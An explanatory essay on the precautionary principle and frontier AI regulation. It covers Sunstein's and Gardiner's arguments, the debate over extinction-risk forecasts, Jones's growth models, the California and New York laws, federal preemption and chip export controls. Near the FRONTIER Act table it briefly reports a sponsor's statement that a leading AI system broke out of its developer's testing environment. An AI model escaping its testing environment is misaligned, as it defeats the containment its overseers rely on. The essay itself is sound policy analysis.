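Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak forms of the precautionary principle but considers them a truism, useful mainly against companies that demand proof of harm before they will accept any rule. He would match the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to more research, better evidence to disclosure, and strong evidence to controls. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

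### Why the strong form forbids everything

Sunstein made the objection in that article and again in a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005).

1. The strong form forbids any step that might cause serious harm, unless somebody has shown that it will not.
2. Regulating is a step, and so is deciding not to regulate.
3. Regulation can do serious harm by keeping from people something that would have saved them, such as a new medicine. It can also push them towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal.
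4. Nobody can usually show that a regulation will do no harm of either kind.
5. The strong form therefore forbids the regulation, the lack of regulation and every compromise between them.

He concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all", which is a different complaint from saying that it is too cautious.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In 2001 the government was considering cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit, which seems the precautionary choice, would cost more than $200 million a year and might save between five and 112 lives. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug wells with worse water.

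Sunstein argues that people think the principle guides them because they notice only some risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, assume that nature is benign, and worry about whatever danger comes most easily to mind. They then apply the principle only to that danger.

The same difficulty arises with a two-year pause in training more powerful AI models. Suppose the pause would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 100,000 lives on average. Suppose the new models also have an even chance of leading to a cancer treatment that saves 150,000 people a year. Delaying it by two years would then cause 150,000 deaths on average. The developers can't show that their models are safe and the government can't show that its pause is safe, so the strong form forbids both. If the pause cut the chance of disaster by 0.2 points instead,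 it would prevent more deaths than it caused, but the strong form would still forbid both.

A supporter could answer that the principle should cover only harms that people cause, not benefits they fail to provide. In this example, cancer kills the patients, and many people think killing is worse than failing to save. That view is respectable, though the patients may disagree. This answer addresses delayed medicines but not coal smoke, which kills people who would otherwise have been unharmed.

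### Three attempts at repair

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel treats the principle as a template with three parts to fill in: the kind of harm, the amount of evidence, and the precaution. The completed version must be consistent, so it cannot also recommend against the precaution it calls for. It must also be efficient, so it must favour the cheaper of two precautions.

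One version of the principle might require developers to stop training larger models if there is a scientifically plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe. This version fails the consistency test if stopping could also plausibly lead to a catastrophe, for example by letting a hostile government that kept training gain a decisive military advantage. Lawmakers would then have to demand stronger evidence before acting, or choose a milder precaution, such as securing model weights and testing for dangerous abilities.

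Steel's version answers the charge that the principle forbids everything, but it depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". Another philosopher, Neil Manson, had objected that any precaution might, for all anyone can prove, end in catastrophe. Steel can exclude far-fetched catastrophes by requiring a scientific mechanism, but the risk that a hostile government will catch up during a pause is harder to exclude, and people who disagree about how likely that is will disagree about the pause. The efficiency test is also limited, because it picks whichever of two precautions has the smaller drawbacks without showing that either is worth taking.

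Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, proposed a narrower rule in 2006. It uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats Gardiner's example. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B. If you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, you might sensibly prefer A. Gardiner therefore applied maximin only under three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

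- The chooser has no reliable information about the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The risky option could end in a way that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the worst outcome must be realistic. These limits make the rule hard to dispute, but also least useful when the choice is difficult, because someone who hardly wants the prize and dreads the loss would refuse the bet anyway. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects his whole approach, arguing that several different practices, such as those of navigators, match people's idea of precaution better than any single rule.

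In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein found maximin appealing where the worst outcome is catastrophic and science can't give it a probability. For other risks, he wanted governments to weigh the costs and benefits. In a 2024 essay, he was less comfortable with maximin because removing the worst case might be very expensive or dangerous, create new risks that nobody can estimate, or rule out "miracles", very good outcomes whose probability is also unknown. He described the end of the essay as a "mildly desperate" request for help.

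He has a more practical suggestion for cases where people know the range of possible outcomes but not the odds. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government can adopt it because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. The same method can help when officials have no idea exactly how much a rule would reduce a risk. A rule that costs $10 billion a year and guards against a $5 trillion attack pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, and officials may be able to judge whether it would do that. The method fails when a technology's benefits and harms could each be anything from nothing to the fate of the human race.

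### Does frontier AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

Human extinction is clearly an outcome that people can hardly accept, but it is much less clear that they care little about the benefits AI might bring. Gardiner's rule applies only if people would hardly miss those benefits, and a patient who hopes that AI will find a cure would miss them very much. Supporters of strict controls may reply that any gain is small beside extinction. But people can still care about a gain that is small beside the possible loss. They drive to the beach, for example, even though the pleasure of a day there is small beside death in a car crash.

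The answer also depends on which precaution is being considered. Three months of testing before each release would delay the gains a little, and most people might hardly notice, while a permanent ban would give them up entirely. The same rule could therefore support the tests but not the ban.

A ban on advanced AI doesn't guarantee safety either. People could still die in a nuclear war, or in a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. If these dangers are realistic enough to count, the worst outcome is much the same with or without AI, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

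### Odds that nobody can check

Of Gardiner's conditions, frontier AI most plausibly meets the one about unknown probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low figure, but it would describe today's systems and not the ones people fear. Forecasters can also reason from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones. There is no such theory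 of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters have only personal judgement left.

The judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events, and had them try to persuade one another for months. They gave these chances that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

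| | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster's past success does not show whether to trust their estimates of very unlikely dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure which was better. A forecaster with a good record on elections could therefore give a 1 per cent probability to a danger whose real chance is one in a million.

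A government can't escape the problem by doing nothing, because refusing a law also implies a view of the odds. Let C be the cost of a law, p the chance of a disaster, L the loss, and r the share of the risk that the law removes. The law is worth having if:

p × r × L > C

Suppose a law costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $5 trillion disaster. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance of the disaster were below 2 per cent, even if no official has stated that figure. Treating every possibility as equally likely would not help because, as Sunstein points out, that assumption is also arbitrary.

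Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants a restriction must justify the risk estimate behind it. This is a view about when a government may use force, and it does not depend on the size of the risk. Someone could accept it and still privately think the risk is large, and better forecasts would not refute it.

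But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could know this. More plausibly, they advise governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, which would presumably include repairing vulnerable software. This leaves out policies that are justified only if the danger is real, which are the ones in dispute. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, also finds little evidence behind experts' guesses, but recommends that policymakers add other tools for handling uncertainty.

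Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, as Bostrom's argument about future generations suggests, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it could justify any law. It could also justify the opposite law, since somebody can always imagine how regulation might cause extinction. A rule like Gardiner's, that a danger must be realistic, blocks this reasoning, although no one can say exactly which dangers are realistic. The worry is weak when the estimated risk is 1 or 3 per cent, because people routinely insure their houses against much smaller chances of fire.

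*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons to give special weight to the worst case. One is a dislike of unknown odds, which might lead a government to use the experts' estimate of 12 per cent rather than their estimate of 3 per cent. The other is a dislike of risk itself. Better forecasts would weaken the first reason but not the second, because a risk-averse person may refuse a bet even when the odds are known and favourable.

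### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumed that the odds were known and asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using AI raises everybody's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

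yearly risk × value of a year of life (as a multiple of consumption) < growth rate

At first the left side is 1 per cent × 6, or 6 per cent, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with another dollar of spending, and they should stop when that year is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

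| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the left side would start at 12 per cent and nobody should use AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The model shows how sharply the answer changes, but a government can't use it to work out which row of the table applies.

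In his second model, people face the whole risk at once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The next table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for three possible rewards.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
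| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because spending can make people only so much better off. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk. Jones in effect discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so with a 1 per cent death rate a person can expect the equivalent of 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50, years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. A person who cared only about staying alive would accept a 25 per cent chance of immediate death in exchange for the lower death rate, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50.

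Gardiner's condition about small gains is therefore nearly met if AI only makes comfortable people richer, but far from met if it cures their diseases. The condition may also hold for some people and not others, since Jones finds that the poor should be more willing to gamble than the rich because extra consumption would benefit them more.

In the model, greater concern for future generations sometimes favours taking more risk. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, a lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight, cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. This happens largely because the model's birth rate is fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. Anyone who doubts that a larger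 population is better in proportion to its size can reject the result.

Jones also treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, though he notes that many people feel otherwise and would accept less risk. In the second model, people must adopt AI now or never, though he accepts that it may be best to wait while researchers make it safer. On his figures, if AI would halve the death rate at once, 0.5 per cent of the population would die in a year's delay who would otherwise have lived. Counting only the survival of people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

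In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took the development of AI as given and considered spending on safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. His main case assumes a 1 per cent existential risk over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. The calculation counts only people now alive, so it does not depend on trillions of future lives.

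Nobody has data on how much such spending would reduce the risk. When Jones varied his assumptions in ten million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, where the risk was small or the spending did little good. With the other assumptions of his main case unchanged, the best level is zero if the risk over the decade is 0.1 per cent. If the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent were spread evenly over the years to 2100, it would come to about 0.05 per cent a decade, too low to justify any spending in his model. The AI experts' 3 per cent would come to about 0.4 per cent a decade, which is enough to justify some.

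## What do sceptics say against laws on frontier AI?

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, but American legislators have been borrowing from it or trying to avoid its faults ever since.

### California's SB 1047

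SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. Probably no model then in use was that large. A developer that wanted to train one had to:

- protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control
- write and follow a safety plan, and test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage
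- hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill relied on lawsuits by the state's attorney general rather than a licence, so developers did not need official approval to release a model. If a violation caused serious harm, a court could fine the developer up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million.

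Some of the fiercest objections came from people who publish or use open models. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to help with weapons, and a criminal cheaply retrains it to comply. SB 1047 would have required the company to take reasonable care to prevent this. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that no developer could predict every use of a model, and that the bill would hurt the universities and small firms that depend on open models.

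Wiener had already amended the bill so that developers did not have to shut down copies outside their control. Supporters added that the bill would stop a company from publishing weights only if the model could help to kill many people and anyone could remove its safeguards. In 2024 nobody had shown that such a model existed, so critics saw the bill as a burden that no known danger justified. The hacking abilities that AISI measured in 2026 strengthen the supporters' answer, at least for cyberattacks.

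The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objected to holding developers responsible for what their customers do. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate the bomb. But a motor is a small and easily replaced part of a bomb, whereas a model that explains how to make a pathogen might supply the one thing a terrorist lacks. Supporters also noted that American courts could already hold a careless developer liable, so the bill partly wrote down a duty that judges might have imposed after a disaster. Its fines were tiny compared with the harms it described, and would have done little about companies that cannot pay.

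In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model even when someone used it for something trivial. Meeting the first objection would widen the law, while meeting the second would narrow it. The second is also a poor guide to risk, because one customer can use a powerful model to book restaurant tables while another uses the same model to plan an attack. In the same message, Newsom rejected the view that governments should wait for a catastrophe before acting.

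### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend something better. They favoured transparency, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The largest fine is $1 million per violation. The law does not require yearly audits or a way to shut a model down, nor does it forbid the release of a dangerous model.

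New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and brought the text close to California's law.

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53 for its restraint. A sceptic has reasons to accept such a law. Officials need much less knowledge because they do not have to judge whether a model is safe. Small companies escape the most expensive duties. And if the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer wastes some time on a document but can still sell the model.

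A law that costs so little to comply with may also achieve little. Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a short, general plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois has since passed a law that adds audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. His argument is close to Stigler's account of regulation, but he draws the opposite conclusion and wants a federal agency with the staff and authority to license the auditors.

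### Should Washington override the states?

Preemption means federal law displacing state law. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. It would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, but offered almost nothing to replace the laws it blocked. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. By November Republicans were seeking support for another attempt, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

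Thierer made the case for preemption to a House subcommittee that September, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and more than 130 in New York. He asked Congress to:

- override state rules on frontier models and leave their safety to two federal standards bodies
- override state laws that require audits or impact assessments for bias before anyone uses an AI system
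- let states go on punishing harmful uses of AI under their general laws.

Thierer thought Congress could consider "light-touch" rules, including transparency requirements and tailored liability, if they passed a strict cost-benefit test. His objection to SB 53 is therefore partly that a state wrote it rather than Congress.

People who distrust central rules can support federal preemption of state AI laws without contradiction if they want less regulation in total. Thierer argues that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce so that states can't obstruct it. He also argues that states stop being laboratories when one of them sets the rules for all. A company can't easily train one model for Californians and another for Texans, so it will train one that satisfies the stricter state. Hayek made a related argument in a 1939 essay on federations. He expected a common market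 to prevent member states from regulating much, and thought they would agree on too little for the central government to regulate much either.

The arguments about knowledge support preemption less well. Thierer says state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He may be right, but in saying so he concedes that some officials know enough to oversee frontier models. National rules also remove the chance to compare one state's results with another's. Thierer cited Colorado's law on biased algorithms as a warning, and Colorado has since replaced it with one that puts lighter requirements on businesses. The state corrected its own mistake, if it was one, and other states could observe the result.

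The complaint about a confusing patchwork is stronger for bills on hiring and lending, where states define terms such as "high risk" differently, than for laws on frontier AI. Bullock points out that the transparency rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical. Three months after Thierer quoted Governor Hochul's worry about each state having its own rules, she signed a version of the RAISE Act that largely copied California's law.

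She did so just over a week after President Trump tried to discourage such laws with an executive order in December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework urging it to set a single national standard.

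### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium. Trahan had wanted more oversight, and said the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a deal. The draft included federal rules much like SB 53's, outside auditors licensed by the government, and $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

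Bullock called this the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to judge a state law by its effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on slaughterhouses selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, and the Court found that the sales ban in effect regulated how they operated. Similarly, a state might require companies to offer children only chatbots that never encourage self-harm. If a developer could comply only by training the model differently, a court might treat the law as a rule about development.

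Bullock thought the draft would also remove parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to make child sexual abuse material. He worried more about laws not yet written. States had passed AI laws much more easily than Congress, so a three-year ban could leave the country with 2026 rules while models became far more powerful by 2029. Others thought the federal rules offered in exchange for the ban were too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

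The sponsors narrowed the deal in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would stop states only from adding duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets, and lists laws protecting children among those that would survive. Like the two Californian bills, the Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

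| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | FRONTIER Act (introduced 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None | Yearly audit, and continuing assessment of the biggest developers |
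| Stopping a model | The developer must hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No such duty | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend it for 90 days, and renew |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension |

The FRONTIER Act brings back outside audits and a way to stop a model, both of which Californian legislators had given up to get SB 53 signed. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, one of the Act's Republican sponsors, said one reason for it was that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

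Sceptics will find the Act's test for the biggest developers hard to accept, because it requires their assessors to decide whether a company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. The assessors would need to estimate what the model is worth to millions of users and how likely it is to cause a disaster that has never happened, and nobody can estimate either reliably. In practice they would probably check whether the company does what its competitors do, which may be useful but is much less than the test requires.

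Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

### After the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects the new Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act within a few months, with narrower preemption and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because AI companies may soften their opposition and the defeat could lead him to change his advisers.

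In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argues that a moderate bill has the best chance of becoming law, because it has to get past a president who prefers light regulation and can veto it. On Hashim's early count, the Democrats could have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. The Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, reports that some on the left want to curb the development of superintelligence, while Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact".

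A veto can stop new federal rules, but sceptics also want federal law to preempt state laws. If Congress and the president can't agree on a law, the existing state laws stay in force and states can pass more. Sceptics therefore need Democratic votes, and will probably have to accept some federal duties to get them. They can't rely on Republican states to avoid regulating AI either. Several have passed AI laws in the past two years, though a lawyer whom Bracy interviewed considers these less far-reaching than the laws of Democratic states.

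### Europe's delay

The European Union, whose model Thierer warned Congress against, has been postponing part of its AI Act. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most of these uses, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

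Sceptics can fairly say that Europe legislated before it knew how to carry out the law. But the delay in applying the law does not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. Europe eased its rules for everyday uses of AI, where experience with similar products helps most, and kept its rules for frontier models.

### Would controls fail even if the danger is real?

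Someone can believe that frontier AI is very dangerous and still oppose controls on developing it because they think the controls would not work. The physicist Steven Koonin, a former official at the US Department of Energy, makes this case in a paper for the Hoover Institution, *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own countries, for example in hiring or medicine. But he doubts that they can restrain the development of more capable models worldwide, and gives three reasons.

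Koonin thinks verification is the hardest problem. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium and large plants that satellites can see. A biological weapon leaves fewer traces, but a company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence, and spies may notice if a country vaccinates its own people against an unusual disease. He thinks AI inspectors would have nothing comparable to check. Researchers have published the methods, and he writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" to rent the chips. A data centre that trains a model also looks like one that forecasts the weather.

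Koonin also argues that governments keep their promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. They have signed many climate agreements and missed most of the targets. The temptation to cheat on an AI treaty would be greater, because AI brings military power as well as wealth. A treaty would restrain democracies, the countries he worries about least, because courts and journalists would expose them if they cheated, while authoritarian states could cheat in secret.

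His remaining reason is that AI does too much good. Few people lost anything when their government gave up nuclear weapons, but limits on AI could deprive patients, farmers, teachers and programmers of something they want. He thinks no government could resist them all for long.

This last claim is the weakest. By Olson's reasoning, a patient who might benefit from a future model has little reason to lobby for it. Voters have also shown that they will restrain AI when its harms are local. Hashim reports that they passed more than 30 local measures against data centres in November, and that Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. Those voters seem to have been concerned mostly with electricity and land, as Koonin says such critics are, rather than catastrophic risk, but a moratorium slows the training of new models whatever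 its motive.

### Chips and data centres

Koonin's claim about verification is much more convincing for small models than for frontier ones. Training his example, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, and rented for $2 an hour, the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $8.8 million.

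| Model | Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koonin's example | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,800 | $9 million |
| A model at the American threshold | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $139 million |

A customer could plausibly hide 1,800 chips among a large cloud company's ordinary business, but hiding 29,000 would be far harder. The largest developers now use many more than that. Koonin himself lists the concentration of frontier development in "a small number of private companies" as a legitimate concern, although he says elsewhere that hundreds of institutions are pursuing it.

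The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. Governments could ask these companies to record who buys the chips, and then send inspectors to data centres to count the chips. International inspectors already visit uranium enrichment plants, even though these have innocent uses, as data centres do. The plants can make fuel for power stations as well as for bombs.

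This control applies to training, so it can't recover weights that someone has published or stolen. It also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, training that takes 29,000 chips today could be done with about 1,100 three years from now. Controls on chips could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps for long enough to repair software or stock vaccines, but not prevent it for ever.

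The United States is now testing how well such controls work. It has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres in other countries. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers should fall further behind if chips are a real point of control, but the rule should make little difference if Koonin is right that anyone can get the computing they need.

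Two weeks was too short a time to judge the rule, and its effect will depend partly on how well officials enforce it. Smugglers and China's own chipmakers may fill part of the gap, and a slowdown could have other causes. Even a success would show only that one country can deny chips to another. It might also encourage China to build a supply chain that nobody else can inspect, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

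The rule is also awkward for sceptics because it requires a company to get permission from Washington before supplying a general-purpose technology, and officials must predict what the customer will do with it. Anyone who supports the rule but rejects licences for AI models needs to explain why officials know enough for one task and not the other. National security may be part of the answer, but supporters of AI licences also cite it.

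### Competition with China

Koonin calls a policy that slows Western developers without slowing others "strategic abdication". Thierer told Congress that a patchwork of state laws would be like the country shooting itself in the foot at the start of a race. The argument also appeals to some Democrats. Rep. Sam Liccardo argues in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, an opinion article on his website, that slowing down would ensure that China writes the rules for the next century.

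How much a law helps China depends on what it delays. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and a law makes them test each model for a month before release. If they keep training the next model during the tests, their lead in released products falls to five months and stays there. A law that slowed all their research by 10 per cent would set them back six months over five years, erasing their lead. Publishing a safety plan, as SB 53 requires, delays neither releases nor research. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to a pause or a slow approval system, but a weak one to SB 53.

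It also assumes that the race is worth winning. The historian Niall Ferguson, Koonin's colleague at the Hoover Institution, thinks the race is a large part of the danger. In his paper, as Koonin describes it, Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear brinkmanship to argue that the United States and China should move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control. He and Koonin agree that the danger is grave but disagree about whether two rivals can make a deal that both will keep.

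Ferguson's approach has a good precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers each had, although neither trusted the other. Each could count the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Both had a selfish reason to agree, because they were spending heavily on an arms race that could have killed everyone. If American and Chinese leaders came to believe that an AI accident in either country could ruin both, they would have a similar reason to keep their word. Koonin's prediction that governments will cheat depends on their continuing to see AI mainly as an advantage.

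Koonin's argument also has a precedent. In 1972, governments signed a convention that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

He would still try for narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the computers that control nuclear weapons. Most governments have an interest in banning these uses, so his second and third objections hardly apply. But these agreements would be at least as hard to verify as a broader treaty. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but may be unable to tell whether a laboratory is using a model to design a pathogen or a vaccine. Governments would be less willing to sign a limit on large training runs, though it would be easier to check.

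Time is a problem for Ferguson because the launcher freeze came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and the missiles changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up.

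## Does government control of AI create a danger of its own?

Koonin expects governments to fail at controlling frontier AI, but other sceptics worry more about what governments would do if they succeeded. A government that decides who may use the best models can offer them first to its friends, withhold them from its critics, or reserve them for its own intelligence services and military. This can happen even without a dictatorship, because an official with a vague instruction to protect national security can delay one company's application for a month, and nobody outside the office will know whether the reason was safety or a speech by the company's chief executive that offended the government.

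AI could also make an abusive government stronger. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989, and even more informers, to watch a population of 16 million. A state with a model that can read every message in the country would need far fewer people to watch its population, so it would depend less on the willingness of its staff and informers to obey.

### Known rules and official discretion

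Hayek wanted to prevent arbitrary power by limiting officials to "rules fixed and announced beforehand". In *The Road to Serfdom*, he compared such rules to a highway code, which tells drivers how to behave but lets them choose where to go. A government that relies on discretion is more like a policeman who tells each driver where to go.

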